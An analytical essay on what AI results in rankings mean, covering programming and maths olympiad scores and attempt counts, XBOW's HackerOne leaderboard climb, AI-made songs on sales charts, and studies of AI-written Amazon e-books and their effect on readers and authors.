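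Writing the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. Reviewing the attempts therefore took about as many tokens as producing them, even in a contest where hidden tests grade the final answers automatically. The review was still imperfect. The best program was in one of the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but a problem's subtasks share its 50 submissions, so a program from the 40th-ranked cluster might never be submitted.

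### Learning from the scoreboard

Human contestants look at the score for each submission before they write the next one. Ficek and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind GenCluster, gave their system the same opportunity. Their method, GenCorrect, works in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system drops any that don't compile.
2. The system picks ten that differ as much as possible. It starts with one program and keeps adding the candidate c whose closest match z among those already picked is furthest away, which means the c with the largest value of min_z [1 − sim(c, z)], where sim measures similarity. Every other candidate then joins the group of the pick it most resembles, and a rule of thumb that ignores contest scores chooses one program from each group.
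3. The system submits these ten programs and gets back a score for every subtask.
4. It updates its best score so far on each subtask. In the next round the model sees these scores and three earlier programs, which the system has chosen to preserve solved subtasks, target the remaining gaps and keep some variety.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the allowance of 50. The team tested two models on IOI 2025. Nano-CC is small, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and uses only 3 billion of them at a time. Ultra-CC is about 18 times as large.

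| Attempts on IOI 2025 | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect after round 1 (10 submissions) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect after round 5 (50 submissions) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 attempts, counting the best on every subtask | 461 | 505 |

With one attempt per problem, Nano-CC scored 291 points, 147 short of gold. With 50 submissions and feedback, it finished 30 points above the gold threshold. Before contest training, the same model scored 130 on one attempt per problem. Training therefore added 161 points, and repeated attempts with feedback added another 177, slightly more than half of this model's total improvement.

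Extra attempts are still not a substitute for ability. With 200 attempts, the untrained model scored 272, less than the trained model scored with one. Better models also gained more from extra attempts. Going from one attempt to 200 added 142 points for the untrained model, 170 for Nano-CC and 201 for Ultra-CC. The two trained models were only 13 points apart on a single attempt but 44 apart on 200, so single-attempt scores can understate the difference in what models can find.

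The effect of the feedback is harder to measure. Fifty submissions with feedback did about as well as 200 without it, which suggests that seeing the scores helped the model. But GenCorrect generated up to 1,000 programs per problem over five rounds and selected among them, so part of the gain could come from the larger pool. The score reported for each round is the best achieved up to that point, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from the larger pool.

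The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team contest for university students, offers a partial check. Its judges reveal only whether a program passes every test. On the 12 problems of the 2025 finals, GenCorrect raised the number solved from 8.6 to 9.4 for Nano-CC and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC, and both stopped improving after two or three rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores do. That is plausible, but the remaining problems may just have been too hard.

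### Outscoring the best student

The team then built a version of Ultra-CC for IOI 2026 and ran it during the contest, before the problems were public. To fit more attempts into the time allowed, the team stored the model's numbers at lower precision and had it predict several tokens at a time, which made it generate text 3.7 times as fast on the same hardware. The team accepted these changes even though they lowered the model's single-attempt result on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 percent of the available points.

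In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and ran them on generated tests to find the ten most promising. In total, it could write 1,800 programs per problem to submit 50. The run used 760 Nvidia GB300 processors at its peak.

The AI system scored 535.4 points. The best student scored 498.27, and Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously beaten the top human on an IOI problem set. The run followed the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. The team says the comparison had equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. In five repeats after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one repeat scored lower than the best student.

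Whether a score beat the best human also depended on the year. An OpenAI system scored 533.29 at IOI 2025, almost the same as the 535.4 scored on the 2026 problems, but that was only good enough for sixth place. The 2025 winner scored 591.23. The 2026 problems were evidently harder for people, which may make 535.4 the more impressive result, but we can't tell from the two ranks alone.

### Contests where attempts explain less

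If AI systems won medals mostly by making extra attempts, they should do worst where the rules limit attempts or where even a huge number of programs is unlikely to include a correct one. Results from July 2026 suggest that the best systems no longer rely mostly on extra attempts.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites only 12 people to each division of its World Tour Finals, based on a year of results. In the heuristic division, contestants spend hours improving an approximate solution to one open-ended problem. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) set no penalty for resubmitting but required five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 submissions in ten hours. OpenAI's model led for most of that contest and finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers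 at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, where the problems have exact solutions.

A year later OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they hoped would favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. A lucky submission could not explain the win, because the final ranking used only each contestant's last working submission, which AtCoder ran on new inputs (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026).

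The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, scoring 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and no human finalist solved problem C or problem E. Two hours into the seven-hour contest, the system had made multiple failed attempts at the two hardest problems, and it solved the first of them after about three hours. Each failed attempt added five minutes to its penalty time, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), but penalties only separate contestants with equal scores, so the system would still have won with hundreds of failed attempts.

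However, the human finalists also had seven hours and could resubmit on the same terms. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said on the contest's livestream that the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. He also described the system as a model plus a small program for using more computation during the contest. Without a score for the model alone, outsiders can't tell how many points that program added. Given the rapid improvement, the model itself had probably become much better, because programs for sampling and sorting many answers had existed for years.

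### Perfect scores for a few dollars

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) leaves the least room for extra attempts. Students hand in one written answer to each of six problems and learn their marks only afterwards. Each answer gets from 0 to 7 points, so the maximum is 42. A system can still write many proofs for a problem, but it has to choose which one to submit without feedback from the official markers.

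The score needed for gold also varies from year to year. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* gives cut-offs of 32 points in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants won gold. The cut-off was 29 again in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored exactly 35, the minimum for gold that year but six points above the 2024 cut-off. Scientific American noted that 26 students outscored OpenAI's system, five of them with full marks.

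In 2026, seven of the olympiad's 666 contestants scored the full 42 points, according to the official scoreboard as reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The olympiad's own *Team Score Distribution* pages (2026) show that three of the seven were in the Chinese team, two were in the American team and one was British. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had also scored 42. Xiaohongshu said that the olympiad's organisers graded the answers and that the rules barred human help. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models and reported that each scored 42.

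A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has become cheap. The software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and published the costs in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for $3.23. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 41 points for $17.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller Chinese model, got 30 points, one above the gold line, for 12 cents.

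The 12-cent headline figure leaves out the cost of discarded attempts. Cline ran every model several times, took its best score on each problem and gave the price of only the best run. A student can't combine the best answers from several sittings. With two fewer points, DeepSeek would have earned silver. Language models also did the marking, and small disagreements over partial credit matter most near a cut-off. The claim that a perfect score costs little is much more secure, because even a hundred runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost only about $323.

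A perfect score is weak evidence of reliability because a contest has only six problems. If a system has the same chance p of solving each problem, it solves all six with probability p⁶. At p = 0.9 that is 53 percent, and at p = 0.61 it is still about one in twenty. If a tester counts the best of five independent attempts at each problem, a system with p as low as 0.17 will still get full marks one time in twenty. Das's four perfect scores are better evidence than one, since they make 24 problems solved out of 24. If each model had a single run, a success rate below about 88 percent would rarely produce that result. These figures are rough because they treat the problems as independent and equally hard, which they are not.

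While systems were still near the gold line, a medal showed that some combination of model, number of attempts and selection could reach it. Changing the number of attempts could decide the result, as it did for o1-ioi and Nano-CC, so a medal reported without that number was weak evidence of the model's ability. Once several models get full marks (42) with little compute, the number of attempts matters much less, and the medal becomes fairly good evidence that they can solve new olympiad problems. But it no longer distinguishes between them, because a model that barely manages 42 gets the same score as one that could solve far harder problems, and the same score as the seven teenagers who also got full marks.

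### Medals and programming work

A contest problem has an exact specification, needs only a short program and comes with tests that settle whether the program is right. A working programmer often has to find out what a customer wants, change code that other people wrote and keep it running for years. Doing well in contests was never direct evidence that a person or a machine can do that work.

OpenAI therefore tested its models on software tasks separately. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and they can be set beside the same models' results on Codeforces:

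| Change of model | Codeforces rating | Codeforces percentile | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | 11th to 62nd | +8.1 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | 62nd to 89th | +8.6 points |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | 89th to 99.8th | +22.8 points |

The percentiles are misleading here because the last step, which looks the smallest at about 11 percentile points, brought by far the largest gain on real software issues. The ratings matched the gains much better, with about every 50 rating points corresponding to about one point on SWE-bench.

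So contest results had some relation to useful work, at least across four general models from one company that was improving everything at once. The relationship is unlikely to hold for systems built to win contests. With its extra training and full selection procedure, o1-ioi had a Codeforces rating 541 points above o1's. If the same relationship held, it would have gained about 11 points on SWE-bench, but much of its advantage came from sorting thousands of programs with tests made for contest problems. HackerRank Astra, another set of software tasks that OpenAI used, has no public test cases, so attempts can't be filtered that way. Ficek and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not carry over beyond competitive programming.

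## What happens to a rank when machines join the ranking?

A person's rank depends on who else is in the pool as well as on their own skill. Suppose 10,000 people take a programming test and one coder finishes 100th. The coder outperforms 9,900 entrants, which is the 99th percentile. Someone then enters 1,000 copies of an AI system, and every copy scores higher than the coder. If each copy counts as an entrant, the coder is now 1,100th out of 11,000, at the 90th percentile. If the copies count together as one entrant, the coder is 101st out of 10,001, still almost exactly at the 99th percentile.

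The coder's answers are the same in both cases. The percentile is the number of entrants below the coder divided by the size of the pool. Stronger machines increase only the size of the pool, while weaker machines increase both numbers:

| Who is in the pool | Coder's rank | Coder's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 100th | 99.0 |
| plus 1,000 stronger copies, counted as one entrant | 101st | 99.0 |
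| plus 1,000 stronger copies, counted separately | 1,100th | 90.0 |
| plus 100,000 stronger copies, counted separately | 100,100th | 9.0 |
| plus 100,000 weaker copies, counted separately | 100th | 99.9 |

How to count the copies depends on what the rank is for. If the top 1,000 entrants get paid work and each copy can take a place, the coder has 1,000 new rivals and misses out on the work. If the rank is meant to show how unusual the coder's skill is among people, the copies are irrelevant. There is also no natural unit for counting machines, since two products built on the same model could reasonably count as one entrant or two.

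Copies of one system don't all get the same score, either, so their owner can benefit by entering many of them. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and a system's average score equals the coder's, with a spread of 0.3 between copies. One copy would typically finish near 100th place. The best of 1,000 copies would score about 0.97 higher and finish around sixth. A limit of one entry per contestant therefore works only if the organisers treat all the copies as one contestant.

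### One entry per contestant

Advent of Code is a set of small programming puzzles released daily each December. A contestant can solve each puzzle only once, so producing more output helps only if they open more accounts. The global leaderboard rewarded speed, giving 100 points to the first person to earn each star (the reward for solving half of a day's puzzle), 99 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the 100th (Advent of Code, 2024). Someone who came 60th got 41 points. If 41 machine accounts had also finished before that person, the same time would have placed them 101st and earned them no points.

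The organiser, Eric Wastl, removed the global leaderboard after ten years. He says it was one of the largest sources of stress for him, the site's infrastructure and many users. People took it too seriously, and some even tried to overwhelm servers with traffic. Many users also wrongly concluded from their slower times that they were worse programmers.

Wastl does not list AI among his reasons for removing the global leaderboard. Cassel (2025), in *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI*, presents the removal alongside changes meant to discourage AI use, but Wastl's advice against AI comes in a separate answer, where he compares using it to sending a friend to the gym for you. He may have had AI users partly in mind when he complained of people going "way outside the spirit of the contest", but he doesn't mention them. Advent of Code (2026) has no global leaderboard either.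 Private leaderboards remain, and the people who run them decide whether members may use AI.

### Points that add up

Volume matters much more when each accepted submission adds points to a running total. Through HackerOne, organisations invite outsiders to find security flaws in their systems. Bug bounty programmes pay for valid reports, while vulnerability disclosure programmes generally don't. In 2025, XBOW, an AI system from a company of the same name, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it then ranked first in the world for the second quarter.

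XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The table combines the outcomes in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* with the points in HackerOne's *Reputation*, which gives the rules as they stood in early 2026:

| Outcome | XBOW's reports | Points per report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | +7 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, not yet fixed) | 303 | +7 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 | +2 at best |
| Informative (nothing to act on) | 209 | 0 |
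| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the sender closed it |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | none yet |

The programmes had accepted 433 reports, about 49 percent of those judged. If every duplicate described a real flaw that someone else had reported first, about 72 percent of the judged reports were technically right. XBOW writes that programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real problem, which its own counts contradict. The figure of 433 fits better with HackerOne's annual report, which counted just over 560 valid reports from all autonomous agents combined, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*.

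At 7 points each, the accepted reports would be worth up to 3,031 points. Each bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average. About 70 percent of the 3,031 points would come from triaged reports. Most of these went to disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but didn't fix it, and HackerOne takes back the 7 points if such a report closes without being resolved.

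These rules reward a large number of reports even when few of them are valid. A specialist who files 40 reports, with 36 accepted and four informative, gets 252 points before bounties. A machine that files 1,000, with 100 accepted and 900 informative, gets 700. The machine ranks higher even though only 10 percent of its reports were accepted, compared with 90 percent of the specialist's. The penalty for "not applicable" reports discourages guessing. If every failed report lost 5 points, a sender would need more than 42 percent accepted to gain anything. But an informative report carries no penalty, and the two largest groups of XBOW's failures were informative reports and duplicates.

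Programme owners rated about a third of XBOW's reports from the previous 90 days as high or critical in severity, and one finding was a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected more than 2,000 hosts. Waisman concludes that an AI can "perform at the highest level of security research", but a points total is weak evidence for that, because it reflects the number of findings as well as their difficulty. XBOW also earned its rank as a company competing mainly against individuals. Its software worked very fast and chose which targets to attack by likely return, and its staff reviewed the findings before submission.

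HackerOne had admitted AI agents under special rules in February 2025. After XBOW's climb, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the leaderboard "needs to evolve". On 5 August 2025, HackerOne began to distinguish individual researchers from AI-powered collectives. Prins says in the company's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that individuals still find most of the high-impact flaws, though HackerOne has a commercial reason to say so because it depends on human researchers.

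Visitors can now filter the rankings by individuals or collectives and by paid or unpaid programmes. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes another list that counts only high and critical findings. Under a newer rewards scheme, reports to disclosure programmes earn no points, according to HackerOne's notes on the scheme. HackerOne also publishes Signal, a measure of how often a researcher's reports are valid. A thousand extra bad reports would lower Signal, so it is much harder to raise through volume than a total is.

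Separating the lists didn't produce a ranking of unaided people. In the survey BetaNews describes, 70 percent of researchers used AI tools in their work, and those researchers can still be listed as individuals. The volume of reports has also kept rising. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* gives the company's own figures for March 2026, when it received 46,947 submissions, 76 percent more than a year earlier. Roughly a quarter were valid and exploitable, and the other 35,000 or so also had to be reviewed.

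### Charts of weekly sales

A sales chart ranks each song by how many copies people buy. Releasing more songs doesn't add to any one song's total, but it does create more chances for one of them to catch on, and AI makes each extra song very cheap to produce. Suno, an AI music service, claims that every two weeks its users generate as much music as there is on Spotify. The number of sales a song needs to reach a given rank depends on how many people still buy music in the form the chart counts.

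In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an act created with AI, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The radio station 99.5 QYK (2025) cites estimates of around 3,000 sales. Taste of Country gives the same figure and remarks that anyone with a small line of credit could do it. A December issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2025) confirms that Breaking Rust and another fictional act, Cain Walker, reached the chart's top ten that month, but gives no sales figures.

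Human musicians have also topped this chart with few sales. The August issue of *Country Update* (2025) reports that a song by Morgan Wallen, one of the biggest stars in country music, entered at number one with 4,000 copies sold. In January 2024, a Tim McGraw ballad from 2004 returned at number three with 3,000 sales, helped by a price of 69 cents, according to *Country Update* (2024). At that price, 3,000 copies cost $2,070. There is no evidence that anybody bought Breaking Rust's position, but a rank this cheap can't be good evidence of popularity. In the week of McGraw's return, the number one song on Hot Country Songs, a chart that combines several measures, had 21.5 million streams in the United States, so its 4,000 downloads were a tiny part of its audience.

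Chart compilers can change a rank even when people keep listening to the same things. Billboard counts a purchase only if it meets a minimum price, and in 2025 it raised the minimum for digital albums sold directly to fans from $4.99 to $7.99 (Michigan Public, 2025). That makes it more expensive to buy albums in bulk, but the McGraw single shows how cheap a qualifying song could be. Billboard will count YouTube streams again from 2027 (Stereogum, *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts*, 2026), so songs with large audiences there may rise without gaining a listener.

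### Barring machines

In July 2026, record companies proposed that official charts accept only recordings that are "substantially human made". IFPI (2026), the industry's international trade body, adopted the principle for the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with national groups to extend it to more than 20 others. None of these is a US chart, so the principle doesn't cover the one that Breaking Rust topped.

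Australia applied the rule from the chart dated 31 August. By then, according to Fortune (2026), streaming services carried music that people had apparently made with AI tools trained on artists' work without permission. ARIA (2026), the Australian industry association, now excludes wholly AI-generated tracks and can remove them retrospectively, though artists can appeal. Its chief executive calls the charts "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes", but that is no longer quite accurate, because they now measure only music that is at least partly human-made. If ARIA removes the number two song, every song below it moves up a place without gaining listeners.

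The boundary is also hard to draw. ARIA classes a recording as AI-generated if AI produced the lead vocal or a key instrumental part, and as AI-assisted if people performed those parts. A songwriter who writes every word and note but uses an AI voice is therefore excluded, while a singer who performs a song written by AI appears to qualify. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) makes this criticism and calls the gap unenforceable. According to *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026), much of the system relies on labels that travel with a recording from its distributor to the streaming services. These labels can't be used to detect an uploader who lies about how the recording was made.

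A ban that organisers can enforce preserves the comparison between people. The coder stays 100th out of 10,000, which is what employers choosing among human applicants or contest organisers awarding prizes to people need to know. But the ranking no longer measures AI. A number-one song on a chart closed to machines doesn't show whether a machine could have made a more popular one. The human pool still changes, because new people join and those already in it learn from AI between contests.

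### Scoring machines against a past human pool

A tester can give a machine the same tasks as a past group of people and report where its score would have placed among theirs. The Nvidia team did this when it worked out that GenCluster would have come 26th among the students at the 2025 informatics olympiad. In the example of the coders, a system that outscores 9,950 of the original 10,000 gets the 99.5th percentile whether its owner runs one copy or 1,000, and no person loses a place. Scores from 2026 and 2030 would also be comparable if the tasks and conditions stayed the same.

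Keeping the tasks the same is difficult. Once the problems are public, later models may have trained on the answers, but new problems may be easier or harder than the old ones. With a fixed pool, a system slightly better than the best of the 10,000 people also gets the same percentile as one that is far better. The pool becomes outdated too, since the scores of people who took a test without AI in 2024 are a poor guide to whether a machine can outperform people who use AI in 2026.

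A fixed pool is still clearly better for measuring AI than a live ranking that any number of machines can join. Organisers can combine it with a ban, so that only people compete for places and machines get a separate, unofficial score. But a fixed pool doesn't limit the number of attempts. If HackerOne compared machines with its human totals from 2024, XBOW's score would still rise with every accepted report, so the comparison would also need a limit on reports or working hours. A fixed pool hardly works for sales charts, because 3,000 downloads would have ranked much lower when more people bought music as downloads, so the sales figure for "Walk My Walk" is more informative than its rank in any year.

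## Has the flood of AI books produced better books?

Amazon's e-book store is a much larger test of the effects of abundance than a music chart. About 100,000 new English-language titles appeared there each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025, by which time large language models could write at length. The most popular new books don't seem to have improved, but those ranked a few hundred places lower have, and readers have gained a little from them. Authors in some genres, however, appear to earn less per book.

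### Counting readers

Reimers and Waldfogel had no access to Amazon's sales records, so they collected data from its search pages. For each month from 2020 to 2025 and each of 30 categories, such as travel or romance, they recorded how many new e-books the search returned and sampled 160 of them at random. This gave them about 331,000 books, which they weighted to represent all ten million released in those years. They measure a book's quality by the number of people who have rated it. By "quality" they mean whatever makes people buy the book, so a good cover or a famous author counts as much as good prose.

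Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To put all the books on the same footing, Reimers and Waldfogel recorded each one's count on 6 February 2026 and again on 5 April. Comparing books of different ages told them how fast ratings grow at each age, and they used those rates to project every book to 72 months after release:

r₇₂ = r · exp(g₁ + g₂ + … )

Here r is the book's current number of ratings and each g is the growth expected in one of the periods remaining until month 72. If books typically double their ratings between months 10 and 72, a ten-month-old book with 15 ratings is treated as having 30. A book with no ratings gets a small positive number, calculated starting from the chance that a book of its age receives its first ratings between the two dates.

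The projection is longest for the newest books, which matter most here. A book from December 2025 had four months to collect ratings, and its ratings for the other 68 months are extrapolated from older books, most of them written by people. Ratings are also a rough guide to sales. Among e-books published from 2017 to 2020, the correlation between the logarithms of ratings and of estimated sales was nearly 0.4 after a month and 0.6 after about seven months. Even at 0.6, ratings account for only a little over a third of the variation in log sales, which is good enough for averages over thousands of books but not for judging one book. Reimers and Waldfogel later revised the paper as *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replacing "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which describes the measure better.

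### Finding the AI books

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel inferred AI's influence from when and how fast each category grew. For the May version, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as AI unless Pangram classed its preview as fully human. The detected share was close to zero for 2020 to 2022, then averaged 23 percent of releases in 2023, 34 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025.

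The near-zero result for the early years is the best evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes human-written novels and travel guides for AI, since almost nobody could have written a book with a language model then. The number of releases offers another check. If people had kept releasing books at the 2022 rate and AI had written the rest, AI's share would have been 27, 30 and 58 percent in the three years, close to what Pangram found.

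Undetected AI text is harder to rule out. A preview can't reveal AI text that begins in chapter three, and no detector can show whether a chatbot suggested the plot. Other detectors may be much less reliable. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that the detector Originality.ai rated aspiring novelist Antonio Bricio's manuscript as certainly AI, then as entirely human after he deleted a few sentences.

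### A lower average and an unchanged top

The flood of new books was much heavier in travel and self-help than in literature and fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. Romance roughly tripled, while literature and fiction grew only 1.3-fold.

Readers liked the AI books less. Compared with human-written books from the same category and month, they received 61 percent fewer projected ratings, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower. Their sales ranks, which don't depend on whether readers leave ratings, were also worse.

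The average fell most in the categories where releases grew fastest. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that when releases in a category doubled, the typical new book's projected ratings fell by about 35 percent relative to a category that hadn't grown. But books ranked below 600th in their category and month had more than twice as many ratings as earlier books at the same rank, because the increase in releases outweighed the lower average.

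In the January version, the top 100 books per category and month did not improve, while the next thousand did. In the May version, the top 200 did not improve, while books ranked below them did. This difference may not be a new finding, because the May analysis groups books by rank in sets of 200, and a modest gain among books ranked 101st to 200th could disappear when combined with the lack of gain in the top 100.

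In the January version, a book in 100th place sells an average of 2,291 copies in its first five years, and one in 1,000th place sells 397, counting some loans as sales. The medians are much lower, at 686 and 57 copies. The improvement therefore reached books with real but small audiences.

Some of the most prolific new authors received few or no ratings. In eight smaller categories that Reimers and Waldfogel collected in full, 36 authors who first appeared in 2024 or 2025 had released at least 50 books each. One had 37 ratings across 456 titles, and the others' books had none.

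Part of the gap between AI and human books comes from who uses AI. Authors who debuted after 2022 used it in more than 40 percent of their books, compared with about 10 percent for authors who had published before. Among the experienced authors, the less successful ones used it more. In a sample that followed authors across several books, AI books from 2025 had 78 percent fewer projected ratings than human-written ones. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the difference shrank to 29 percent.

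That same-author difference had been 35 percent in 2023, and the researchers read the narrowing as a sign of better technology. The evidence for this is thin, because the change is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either figure and almost disappears once they account for how many AI books an author had already released. The overall gap narrowed much more clearly, from 89 to 78 percent, mainly because better authors had started using AI.

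### How much readers gained

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate it with a nested logit model, a standard tool in which each reader chooses among all the new books or reads none of them. They treat projected ratings as the number of copies sold.

The January version compared two imaginary markets, one containing only books like those of 2020 to 2022 and the other only books like those of 2023 to 2025. If both had the same number of books, readers would be 13 percent worse off in the second. But with the actual increase, from 3.6 million to 6.7 million books, they would be 21 percent better off. Doubling the original 3.6 million would make the gain 24 percent and tripling it 53 percent, which is the source of the claim that AI could raise surplus by "a quarter to a half" in the long run. The National Bureau of Economic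 Research's summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), gives only about 5 percent for the actual increase and 10 percent for a tripling, and doesn't explain the difference.

The May version estimates how much worse off readers would be if a given year's AI books vanished and the human-written ones stayed. The estimated gain from AI books is now 7.23 percent for 2025. This is a much better estimate of what AI contributed, because the January comparison counted every difference between the two periods as AI's effect, including any growth in human writing, and its largest figure assumed that peak output would last.

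The model's arithmetic can be reduced to one line. If AI books receive a share a of the ratings for a year's new books, and new books are a small part of everything people could spend their time on, then

gain ≈ (1 − a)^(−(1−σ)) − 1

The parameter σ is roughly the share of a missing book's readers who would pick another new book rather than give up. Reimers and Waldfogel set it at 0.443, from their earlier research on Amazon reviews. Working backwards from their estimates gives the share of ratings that AI books must have received:

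| Year | AI share of new books | Implied AI share of ratings | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 1% | 0.44% |
| 2024 | 34% | 6% | 3.26% |
| 2025 | 53% | 12% | 7.23% |

In 2025, AI books made up more than half of the supply of books and about an eighth of the reading. The gain for 2025 rises to 9.8 percent if readers find books less interchangeable (σ = 0.25) and drops to 3.2 percent if they find them more interchangeable (σ = 0.75).

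Even 7 percent may be too high. In this kind of model, any additional book might suit some reader perfectly, and looking for it takes no time or effort. Tripling the number of books without changing their quality would raise surplus by about 84 percent, which is hard to believe for a store that already offered 100,000 new books a month. The blog Conversable Economist calls the wider choice of middling books a modest gain, provided readers can easily ignore the bad ones. Its author, who reads a lot of mysteries, adds that many of them are middling anyway and that AI could have improved some.

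### What happened to sales and revenue

Readers' gains don't show how authors fared. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published genre novels, mainly romance, fantasy and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They drew the sample at random from books that had sold at least a little, and a large publisher gave them daily sales figures up to June 2026. They examined dilution, which they define as a fall in revenue per book and in the market share of human-written books. Dilution also matters in copyright law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on copyrighted books, the judge wrote that dilution could decide such disputes but found no evidence of it before him.

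Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of every book through Pangram and sorted the books by the share of passages that it flagged. The table covers sales up to 90 days after release, including any advance orders:

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
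| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text also made up 10 percent of the books in the top 5 percent by early sales. They underperformed relative to their share of all books at every cutoff for "substantial" the team tried. With a cutoff of 50 percent instead of 25, they were 15 percent of the books and brought in 7.1 percent of the revenue.

Detector errors matter more for the "none" group, because a single flagged passage removes a book from it. Pangram's developers report false alarms on 0.04 percent of human texts. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8 percent of entirely human novels would land in the "light" group and almost none in the "substantial" group.

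The catalog in the sample grew 38.3-fold in a little over three years, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. The catalog count is a running total that starts from zero in January 2023, so even a steady stream of releases would have made it grow 13-fold by early 2026. A fairer comparison uses the number of titles that sold in a given quarter, which grew 19.2-fold. By that count, revenue per selling title dropped by more than half. This comparison is also flawed, because every title in the first quarter was new and most were past their launch by 2026.

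Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore also compared revenue over the same launch period for books released in different years. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI books lowering the average don't fully explain the decline. The exception was the combined genre of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which AI had reached last and affected least. Revenue per human-written book in that genre rose 35 percent.

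The team takes this exception as evidence against a general decline in the market. It is suggestive, but one genre in eight could do well for unrelated reasons. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 for both human-written and AI books, when AI's share was already climbing, which we wouldn't expect if AI books were simply diluting sales. The revenue figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying copies by price, and the sales data don't separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. The decline in revenue per human-written book looks real, but nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

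### AI books among the top sellers

AI books did better near the top as time went on. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text had about 20 percent of sales and made up 31 percent of new entrants to the top 25. These figures are consistent with their 10 percent share of the top 5 percent, which covers the whole period, including 2023, when there were hardly any AI books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues built a separate "top 25" for each genre from the books in their sample, so it is not Amazon's bestseller list. AI books won a growing share of these places even as the places became much harder to get. In the first quarter of 2023, the sample contained about 376 books, an average of 47 per genre, so a top-25 book only had to be in about the top half. By early 2026, there were about 1,800 books per genre, and it had to be in the top 1 or 2 percent.

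Human-written books held 88 percent of the top 25 places in the months and genres with the fewest AI books, compared with 63 percent where AI books were most common. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because AI books will take more of a fixed number of places if they become a larger part of the catalog and each has the same chance as before. The sales lead of human-written books was also about 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where Kindle Unlimited was more widely available. That makes sense if subscribers switch easily between similar books that cost them nothing extra.

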